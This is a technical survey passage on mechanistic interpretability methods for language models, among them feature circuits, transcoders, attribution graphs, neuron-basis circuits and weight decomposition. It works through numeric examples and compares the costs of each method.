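Here f_i is the strength of feature i on this input, v_i is its direction, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. This error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in x. A graph without it would describe a slightly different model, so Marks and colleagues include ε as an extra node.

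Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Each example pairs two prompts that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output score compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The exact effect of a feature is the change in this score when the model processes the first prompt but the feature takes its value from the second. Measuring it takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimate it:

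```
estimated effect = gradient of the score × (value on prompt 2 − value on prompt 1)
```

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. It is exact only if the score changes linearly with the feature. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 1), and the feature a is 0 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

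Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which in the example are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. On Pythia-70M, the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate.

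Neither version solves the problem of interactions. Like noising, both change one feature at a time and miss the inputs to an OR gate.

Marks and colleagues keep the nodes with the largest estimated effects, then estimate the edges between them in a similar way. In a forum post about reimplementing the method for GPT-2 small, David explains why the edge estimates need a correction. If feature A affects C both directly and through B, the gradient of C with respect to A includes both routes. If the total effect is 5 and the route through B contributes 3, subtracting that 3 leaves a direct edge of 2. Without this subtraction, the graph would count the route through B twice.

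### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues searched for circuits using four kinds of sentence and tested them on new examples. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On average, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of it, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. Removing just a few feature nodes from the full model destroyed its performance on the task.

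The comparison somewhat favours the learned features. An error node can carry far more information than a single neuron, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The test also left the earliest layers intact, because they respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues drew for people to read was much less complete, recovering only 21% of the performance with 86 nodes. It covers sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Early features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause about the managers, and later ones promote singular or plural verbs.

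These circuits are close to single-feature circuits at both ends, since only the subject's number varies and only one output score matters. But the path between them depends on context. The circuit for a subject followed by a relative clause overlapped heavily with the one for a subject followed by a phrase such as "near the cars", but less with the one for a simple subject like "The parents". A researcher who extracted the link only from simple sentences would miss features the model uses in longer ones.

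### An edge with a fixed part

A gradient describes the link between two features on one input at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on some prompt. The gradient on that prompt does not show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would activate it too. With sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer, the path between two features runs through many neurons, and each neuron's slope depends on the input.

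A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own features. Each feature has an encoder vector e, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector d, the direction it writes. If feature i in an earlier layer has activation z_i, it adds z_i·d_i to the residual stream. Feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Because the residual stream is a sum, feature i's direct contribution to feature j before the ReLU is

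$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input, while the activation z_i changes with the input. For example, if d_i = (2, 1, 0) and e_j = (0.5, 1, 3), the dot product is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. On an input where z_i = 1.5, feature i contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3.

One feature's effect on another can depend on context even when the weight between them is fixed. For example, if feature j has a bias of −4, feature A contributes 3 when it is on, and feature B contributes 2 when it is on, then j = ReLU(3A + 2B − 4), which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The two weights are constant and positive, but the interaction is +1, and A has no effect unless B is on.

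The fixed part is still useful for generating hypotheses. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same dot product to GPT-2 small's vocabulary to see which word fragments feed directly into a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer, the top fragments included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Polish and similar surnames. Finding these links required no example texts beyond those used to train the transcoder.

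*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that strong connections in the weights often match those the model uses on relevant inputs, but do not always hold across contexts. The method therefore uses the weights only to propose candidates. It picks out unusually large connections, lists the tokens they point to, and runs the model to check which of those tokens activate the feature. A feature that needs several words of context fails this check, so the method cannot describe it by single tokens.

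Attention also depends on context, because how much information it moves between two tokens depends on both of them. Dunefsky and colleagues handle this by multiplying the attention score on the current input by a second dot product, which measures how well the moved information matches the later feature's encoder vector. To build a circuit, they find the largest contributions to the chosen feature, then the largest contributions to those, and so on, keeping only a few paths at each step.

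Transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

### Making the whole graph linear on one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If each feature could write to only one layer, a property that matters in ten layers might need ten features. The largest transcoder for the paper's 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and the largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

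When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. They therefore build a separate version of the modified model for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. This version reproduces the original model's output on the prompt exactly.

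The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds. An edge from feature s to feature t is therefore the activation of s times a weight that sums every linear path between them through the residual stream and attention. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph.

The frozen version can reproduce the original model's output but respond differently to changes. Suppose a layer's activations are 3 along one feature's direction and 4 along another, perpendicular one, and that normalisation rescales them to length 1. Their length is 5, so the first becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If the second feature is switched off, the original model rescales the first to 1, but the frozen version still divides by 5 and leaves it at 0.6, because freezing has removed an interaction between the two features.

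Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows which information moved from one word to another, but not why attention moved it. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has clear paths to that answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where attention goes. If so, a search for a circuit from "National" to the answer would find almost nothing, even though the word affects the answer.

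The graphs are also large. About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method covered every case.

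To test a graph, the researchers changed a group of features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's edges. The effects mostly matched the edges in direction. But the researchers held attention patterns fixed, so these tests could not detect effects caused by changes in attention.

### Addition needs features that interact

One example shows why some links between single features cannot exist. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of two numbers and turns on when the total exceeds a threshold. This feature cannot detect that the sum is 5, because it would have to turn on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their two totals add up to the same amount. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, and the feature would also turn on for a sum of 4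 or 6.

The model therefore needs an intermediate step, in which features respond to particular combinations of the two numbers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one group of features is active because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features support a final digit of 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and combining that estimate with the final digit gives 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the activations of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the path for the final digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as it would if it added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given a final digit of 2, from adding 6 to itself, but the model answered 91, so the account is not exact.

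The path from "ends in 6" to "95" is real on this prompt, but it exists only because the other number ends in 9. A circuit with only the "ends in 6" feature would leave out the second number and predict the wrong answer on most other additions.

### From one prompt to many

To describe links that hold in general, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the fixed weights between features. Many of the largest were interference weights between features that never occur together. They filtered these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

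$$W_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\frac{E[a_i\,a_j]}{E[a_j]}$$

V is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, a is a feature's activation, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, even if V is large. For a feature that promotes the names of games, using this result made many more of the top connections interpretable.

The correction brings back the problem of rare pairs. If feature i is active, at strength 1, on 1% of the inputs where j is active, the formula reduces the weight of their link a hundredfold, even if i has a strong effect on those inputs. It also handles inhibition badly, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If i always switches j off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their link a weight of zero. Links with tiny fixed weights can also rank near the top if their features often occur together.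 Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the results depend on the choice of text.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes features that do not generalise from one prompt to others. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. They then changed the starting year and measured how each of the most influential features affected every possible answer.

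Some of these features worked only near the original prompt. One affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and another only for years from 6 to 14. The top feature for the answer "18" instead promoted numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task.

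A circuit drawn from the 1711 prompt would therefore include features that have no effect when the prompt describes a war that began in 1750. Earlier work on GPT-2 used many prompts to choose neurons and found a cleaner mechanism, and Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might help here too.

The measured effects also didn't match how the features behaved on ordinary text. In passages full of dates, the top feature was most active just before the larger years, so it seemed to be comparing numbers. But its effect measured in isolation showed hardly any comparison. Goodfire tentatively attributes the mismatch to interactions with other features, which the isolated measure ignores, though the measure may also not suit features that write to several layers.

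### A negative result on edges

David applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small on five prompts and concluded that a circuit can contain sensible features and still have uninformative edges. For each prompt, David looked at the feature with the largest direct influence on the next word. That feature matched the model's prediction in only two cases: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

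David then followed the strongest edges back from these two features. For each feature, two of the three strongest sources had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. The two features shared two of these sources, although a closing bracket and the word "question" have little in common. The shared sources may be active on most inputs. An edge measures the size of an effect, so a feature that affects almost everything can have large edges that don't explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

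Five prompts are a small sample, and David judged the features by eye. The post does not measure faithfulness, so it does not contradict the agreement results from Pythia-70M. It reports that removing features with a clear meaning had sensible effects, but the attempt to read an algorithm from the edges failed.

David suspects that ordinary sparse autoencoders are too local, and that circuits need features spanning several layers, as in the work on addition. Goodfire's results are some evidence against this, because its cross-layer features on the same model were also hard to combine into a clear explanation.

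### About a hundred neurons for agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute much of neurons' apparent weakness as a unit for circuits in Marks and colleagues' comparison to the choice of neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear step, which acts on each number separately. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller.

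They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes attention, normalisation and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their values on the current input, then takes the gradient through the resulting linear model. This requires one backward pass instead of ten.

With both changes, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect with about 200. These totals count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Arora and colleagues searched for circuits on 300 pairs of prompts for each sentence type and tested them on 40 others, using the original model instead of the frozen one.

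The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. A circuit can therefore have far too many connections to explain one by one, even when it has few enough parts to list.

They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced this prompt to 257 neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

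The neuron behind that last result has a consistent effect on many prompts, unlike several of the features from the 1711 prompt. The six groups also resemble those Anthropic had found by using a cross-layer transcoder on another model. This is further evidence that readable circuits don't need features spanning several layers. But the groups contain a hand-picked tenth of the circuit's neurons, and Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

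### Products between features

Llama's MLP layers multiply pairs of numbers, and RelP splits the credit for each product between its two factors. If g and u are both 1, their product is 1, and setting either one to 0 reduces it to 0. Full credit for each would total 2, so RelP gives each half. The scores then add up to the product, but they don't show that g and u interact. The sum 0.5·g + 0.5·u would receive the same scores, even though g's effect there doesn't depend on u.

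Products can also make interactions easier to calculate. In a bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no other nonlinear function. For two features A and B, such a neuron might compute

```
(2A + B)·(A + 3B) = 2A² + 7AB + 3B²
```

If A and B are each 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 12 with both. The interaction is 12 − 2 − 3 = 7, which is the coefficient of AB. A researcher who knows the two features' directions could therefore calculate their interaction in this layer exactly from the weights, even if the features never occur together in the data. This method does not work for Llama's layers, because they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors before multiplying.

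Jacobian sparse autoencoders are designed to produce fewer links between features rather than exact ones. Their training also penalises the gradients between the features before a layer and those after it, so that each output feature responds to few input features. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around a given input, so the penalty does not rule out interactions that appear when a feature switches on fully.

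### Features that matter only together

Most graph-pruning methods score each feature separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested whether this discards features that matter mainly in combination. They used public cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the name-completion task and a code-documentation task.

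Their basic method scores features with a gradient estimate much like the one for sparse feature circuits, and keeps the top K for each prompt. The extended version reconsiders features near the cutoff. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a borderline feature b and an already selected feature c recover together, compared with what each recovers alone:

```
synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)
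```

M is the amount recovered from a baseline where M is zero, so this is the pairwise interaction formula with f(0,0) = 0. Synergy is therefore positive for an AND and negative for an OR.

Testing every pair would take too long, so the method samples eight of the selected features as partners for each borderline feature and takes the median synergy. It scales a positive median and adds it to the feature's original score, but ignores a negative one.

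The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pruned model's prediction and the original's, averaged over prompts. Lower is better.

| Task and model | K = 50, basic | K = 50, with synergy | K = 100, basic | K = 100, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Names, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Code, Llama | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
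| Code, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Synergy helped in every case at K = 50 but hardly at all at K = 100. On a separate set of 500 prompts used to choose the settings, the best gain at K = 100 was about 0.001, from a starting value of 1.14. On the name task, 50 features chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen without it, so the method could save a third of the work of interpreting features one by one.

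With 50 features, even the improved circuits recovered only 30% of Llama's performance on the name task and 34% of Gemma's. With 800 features, the basic and extended methods both recovered 76% for Llama and 90% for Gemma.

One feature that the method recovered in Llama responds to words beginning with J. It fell just below the cutoff but had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the first letter to help it recognize names such as "Jacob". The J feature also had a synergy of −0.375 with a feature specific to "Jacob", probably because the two carry overlapping information. A single score therefore cannot capture the J feature's importance, which depends on which other features are present.

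The same experiments give further evidence of redundancy. When Chen and colleagues swapped features one at a time in Llama, an average of only about 255 of the 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt changed the output at all. In Gemma, 185 of 5,190 did. Many of the others may be irrelevant, but Chen and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy and compensation by other features, in which case swapping one feature at a time would miss some that matter.

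The small gains at larger K do not show that interactions are rare. The method would miss a feature that interacts with only one or two others, because the median over eight partners will usually be near zero. It would also miss a feature that has an effect only when two partners are present at once. And the experiments count the features kept on ordinary task prompts, where a rare interaction would barely affect the average.

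### What the dictionary costs

Tracing one link is quick once a dictionary of features exists, but training the dictionary requires broad data. Marks and colleagues say that training sparse autoencoders is the main obstacle to using their method on larger models. Ameisen and colleagues also say that a cross-layer transcoder takes significant resources to train, which they justify by reusing it for many circuits.

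| Study | Before tracing | For one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Train sparse autoencoders for three kinds of activation in every layer | Pairs of prompts and about ten gradients per group of nodes |
| Goodfire | Train 589,824 features on 100 million tokens | One prompt for the graph, about 100 to interpret it |
| Arora and colleagues | No dictionary | 300 pairs of prompts for agreement, or one prompt for a question about a capital |

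Tracing even a single link requires training a whole dictionary of features, unless a suitable one is already public. Even for GPT-2 small, the dictionary needed more than half a million features, and the result matched the model's predictions only 59% of the time. Using neurons instead requires no dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error, though Arora and colleagues relied on descriptions of Llama's neurons that an earlier project had generated.

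Interpreting the features costs extra, about 2.35 US cents each when Chen and colleagues had language models write and check the descriptions. Describing every feature active on one prompt would cost about $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma, compared with at most $2.35 for 100 selected features. Describing Llama's whole dictionary would cost about $12,300. Many of the same features were selected repeatedly across 2,000 prompts, leaving only about 4,400 different ones to describe, at a cost of about $103.

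The broad training provides a list of possible partners for testing interactions, which a search restricted to one feature lacks. On a given prompt, that list has a few thousand active features instead of half a million. It cannot include features that are inactive on the prompt, which are the partners most likely to make the circuit fail on other prompts.

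## Extracting part of a language model's weights: results and costs

Splitting a model's weights into parts removes the need to train a dictionary of features first, but a full split also takes a lot of compute because it has to find parts for everything the model does. Researchers have tried two ways to reduce the compute. Targeted parameter decomposition looks only for the parts that matter on chosen inputs. Sparse Weight Decomposition splits whole matrices with a much simpler procedure, then picks out the parts that matter for a task.

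### Decomposing every weight matrix

The natural baseline is the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed in full. It has four blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Of its 67 million parameters, about 28 million lie outside the embedding, the table that turns tokens into activations. Its training text came from the Pile, a large collection of prose and computer code.

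The method extends the stochastic version that worked on toy networks with a search for the most damaging removals and a penalty on subcomponents that are often active. Without this penalty, training could merge two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent if they never occur together. Some decompositions showed signs of such mergers, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

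The search started with 38,912 candidate subcomponents for the 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 9,972 of them ended up in use. On average, a token needs 205 of these, or about 2%. The table shows how well different selections predict text. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as each selection.

| Parts used | Loss | Share of training run |
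|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random amounts of the unneeded ones removed | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly. Using only the few that count as important on each token gives a clearly worse copy, although it usually produces text similar to the model's.

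Removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents can also do much more damage when a search picks harmful removals than when the removals are random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable. Still, the claim that a subcomponent works regardless of the unneeded ones around it holds only for removals that have not been optimized too heavily to cause harm.

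Decomposing the original weights gave more consistent results than training transcoders. The study replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. Some were trained on the original activations, and others on activations that earlier replacements had already altered. The best ones raised the loss by only 0.18 or 0.32 under the conditions they were trained in, but by about 1.6 to 3.5 under the other conditions. The weight decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both. A transcoder can learn to correct the errors of the transcoders before it, which helps prediction but corresponds to nothing in the original model.

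### Decomposing isolated prompts

The simplest way to reduce the work is to run the same kind of decomposition on very little data. Christensen and Riggs did this with GPT-2 small, applying the stochastic method to a single layer with isolated prompts as data. They also applied the method to a small transformer trained on an artificial task of continuing repeated sequences, and found induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model do this.

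This shows that the method runs on a pretrained language model. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the work did not test the parts against the most harmful removals a search could find. Vigouroux and Sharkey also object that a single prompt leaves each part undetermined along most directions, as in the toy example where (2, 7) worked as well as (2, 0).

### Extracting the parts that process CSS

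The targeted method adds general text and a remainder to fix the undetermined directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the same four-block model, using code in the styling language CSS as the target data. They removed comments from the code so the search would not pick up mechanisms for ordinary English. CSS is a broad target with many input features and outputs, so this experiment is more a test of how much a partial extraction saves than of whether it can isolate a single link.

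The search returned 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition. On average, a CSS token needed about 90 of these subcomponents.

Most of the saving comes from having fewer candidates. Each candidate for a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs takes about 2 × (768 + 3,072) = 7,680 operations per token. The full decomposition had 3,072 candidates for the first matrix of each MLP layer, which take 23.6 million operations per token. The CSS search had 400, which take 3.1 million. Over the whole model, the CSS search had 6,584 candidates instead of 38,912. Storing the CSS candidates takes about 18.5 million numbers. Storing the full set takes about 121 million, four times as many as the matrices it describes contain.

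Each target of this size takes 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model, so about 14 of them would take as much as decomposing everything once. The targeted approach therefore saves compute for a researcher with a few specific questions, but not for one who wants to work through the model topic by topic.

Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the CSS decomposition also matches or exceeds the accuracy of the full one. Its divergence from the original model was 0.45 under the most harmful removals that the search found, while the full decomposition finished training at 0.57. These numbers are not directly comparable, because CSS is narrower than the general text used for the full decomposition. The search in the CSS experiment could also do less damage, because it had to choose one set of removals for a whole batch, while the search in the full decomposition could choose a different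 set for every token.

To check that the 1,638 subcomponents are enough for CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a model made only of those subcomponents. Its divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on every other language they tried, where it often repeated one token, such as "the" in English text or "count" in Python. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.6 would mean that the extracted model gave that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 2 would mean about 14%. The extracted model is therefore clearly specific to CSS, but it only approximates the original even on CSS.

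The reverse test is harder because many of these subcomponents are also used outside CSS, so deleting all 1,638 would damage the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead made a shortlist of subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text, and examined them by hand. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another helps predict a hyphen after a keyword. Deleting any one of the three they present made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

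One of the three subcomponents is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so its effect depends on two features, the indentation and the language. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that such subcomponents carry some information about being in CSS, but they did not work out how. If earlier layers have combined the two features into one direction, a later rank-1 subcomponent can respond to the combination by reading that direction. A circuit that starts at this subcomponent would then be simple only because it leaves out the step where the features interact.

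### Why the parts of a partial extraction differ

A targeted search can merge parts that a full decomposition keeps separate, so the 1,638 subcomponents are not simply the CSS-related members of the 9,972. This is clearest in the smallest experiment on the four-block model, where the target data was two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The targeted search found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts.

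Merging happens when two mechanisms in a matrix always occur together at constant strengths in the target data. Suppose one copies input 1 to output 1, the other copies input 2 to output 2, and the target input is always (1, 2), so the correct output is also (1, 2). A single part that reads along (0.2, 0.4) and writes (1, 2) produces this output, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. On the input (1, 0), this part would give (0.2, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), and the remainder has to supply the difference.

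Some of the reduction in parts is thus real, and some comes from a coarser description. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that researchers have to choose target data that separates the mechanisms they care about. In the example, the data would need inputs where one of the two mechanisms is active without the other. A researcher who does not yet know the mechanisms may have trouble choosing such inputs.

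### Erasing and swapping two completions

The two import prompts come much closer to a single-feature circuit. Python programmers almost always abbreviate the library numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd". The prompts differ only in the library's name, and each has one expected next token. Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the search on a larger model with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside the embedding, about the size of GPT-2 small.

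Deleting each of the 248 extracted subcomponents in turn showed that some mattered only for the numpy prompt, some only for the pandas prompt, and some for both. Some of the shared subcomponents are active at the start of every line of text, so they have little to do with libraries. The subcomponents specific to one prompt come closest to linking one input feature to one output, but they still depend on the shared ones to work.

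Deleting the subcomponents specific to numpy completely suppressed the "np" completion, and deleting those specific to pandas did the same for "pd". The model's predictions on other text barely changed, with divergences below 0.01.

For comparison, Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the naive method, which uses only the two prompts and has no remainder. On those prompts, its subcomponents reproduced the right completions as well as the targeted ones did, but deleting any of them had heavy side effects on general text. This is the strongest evidence that the general text is worth including.

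A second experiment swapped the completions by changing what subcomponents write while leaving their reading directions alone. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents in the same block, one pair in the attention layer and one in the MLP layer. Each pair had one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and the researchers exchanged their writing directions.

The exchange has to correct for differences in activation strength. Suppose the numpy subcomponent has an activation of 2 on its prompt and the pandas subcomponent has an activation of 4 on its own. The original model then writes the "pd" direction at strength 4. After the exchange, the numpy subcomponent would write that direction at only 2, so the edit has to double its strength.

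The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even when these statements appeared within ordinary code. Its predictions on most other text changed little, with divergences below 0.1, including in places where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

The swap is a stricter test than deletion, because training never optimizes parts to have exchangeable outputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they did not select the result from many attempts. The unchanged predictions elsewhere show that the edit affects only one route to "np", as an edit to a precise circuit should. A researcher who wanted to remove all of the model's information about the abbreviation would have to find the other routes too.

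The measure of side effects could miss rare interactions. To judge whether a subcomponent matters on general text, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens, so about 1,000 tokens could have a larger divergence than the reported value. The subcomponent could behave quite differently on those tokens, for example because a rare feature is present, without changing the reported value.

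Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe the task as relatively easy, because the model has memorised two short sequences with fixed answers. A fact that people can express in many ways would need more varied target data. They found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition leaves some redundant mechanisms in the remainder, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to erase a fact completely.

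### Two prompts and 246 million tokens

The import experiment needs only two target examples of three tokens each, but it also uses a lot of general text. The search on the 12-block model ran for 30,000 steps, each with 128 target sequences and 128 general sequences. Each general sequence had 64 tokens, so the search used about 246 million tokens of general text, counting repeats. The CSS search ran for 50,000 steps with 64 general sequences of 512 tokens per step, which comes to about 1.6 billion tokens.

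A dictionary can be reused for new questions, but this method requires another run over general text for each new target, even if the text is the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest that researchers could adjust the ratio of general to target data, but they used equal batches in all their experiments, so it is still unknown how little general text would be enough.

The targeted method thus saves computation, memory and examples of the behaviour in question, but not broad data.

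### Factoring a matrix into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, attack the cost differently. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, most of whose entries can be zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. The unit reads a few of the inputs through A and writes to a few of the outputs through B:

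$$z_i=h\,A_{:,i}\qquad\qquad hW\approx\sum_i z_i\,B_{i,:}$$

Here h is the list of incoming activations and z_i is the activation of unit i. Suppose three inputs each feed the same three outputs in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. The original matrix needs nine nonzero weights for this, but a single unit needs only six, three to read the inputs and three to write to the outputs.

Each unit is a rank-1 piece of the weights, like the subcomponents above, but the method has no auxiliary network to predict which units matter on which input. It sets a limit on the number of nonzero entries and searches for the two matrices, A and B, that best reproduce the original outputs on a sample of text. Finding the best pair exactly is infeasible, so the method alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. After each improvement, it keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.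 A variant uses no text and only tries to make AB close to the original weights W.

This procedure involves no particular behaviour. It splits a whole matrix for everything the matrix does, and a task enters only when a researcher selects units for a circuit. For the name-completion task, for example, Yan and colleagues measure the margin between the model's scores for right and wrong answers, and give each unit the score

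```
score = average over examples of max(0, activation × gradient of the margin)
```

They rank the units once, keep the top k, and replace the activation of every other unit with its average over the training examples for the task. Sufficiency is the resulting margin divided by the margin when no activations are replaced. To measure necessity, they instead replace the activations of the top k units with their averages and measure how far the margin falls.

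The score ignores negative contributions. A unit that adds 2 to the margin on half the examples and subtracts 2 on the other half has a score of 1, although its average contribution is 0. A unit that always lowers the margin has a score of 0, so a circuit without it can look better than the full model. Like other scores computed one unit at a time, this score can also miss interactions between units.

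In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues factor one MLP matrix and leave the rest of the model intact, so activations can bypass that matrix through the residual connection. With the no-text variant on GPT-2 small, a three-unit circuit kept 96% of the margin on a code-documentation task. Part of this result may reflect how little the task depends on that matrix.

### The claim of less than 1% of the data

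The main claim is that the method matches the accuracy of transcoders and parameter decomposition with less than 1% of the data those methods need for training. The main test replaces the second matrix of the MLP layer in GPT-2's layer 8 with sparse factors that have half as many nonzero weights. After fitting on 16,384 tokens, the factors raised the model's loss by 0.0009. Transcoders raised it by 0.0005 and 0.0010 after about 2 million tokens, and a form of parameter decomposition raised it by 0.0009 after about 4 million.

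On Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model, Yan and colleagues fitted one matrix with 2,048 tokens, while the transcoders used 67 to 134 million. Activations from 2,048 tokens can cover at most 2,048 directions, so if a matrix has more inputs than that, the sample does not constrain errors along the remaining directions. The loss on new text stayed about the same, so the errors seem harmless on ordinary inputs, but they could still matter on rare ones. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a matching average loss cannot guarantee agreement with the original model on every input.

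The comparison has other limits:

- The 1% counts only the text used to fit the factors. Scoring the units also takes task examples, which number 600 for name completion and 80,000 for a task about comparing years.
- It compares tokens, not computation.
- The parameter decomposition in the comparison is a modified version that reproduces the matrix's own output instead of the model's predictions. The original adversarial version never came close enough to the other methods for a fair comparison of circuits.
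- Transcoders normally replace a whole MLP layer. When Yan and colleagues let them do so, the results were more mixed, and the transcoder was competitive in several tests.

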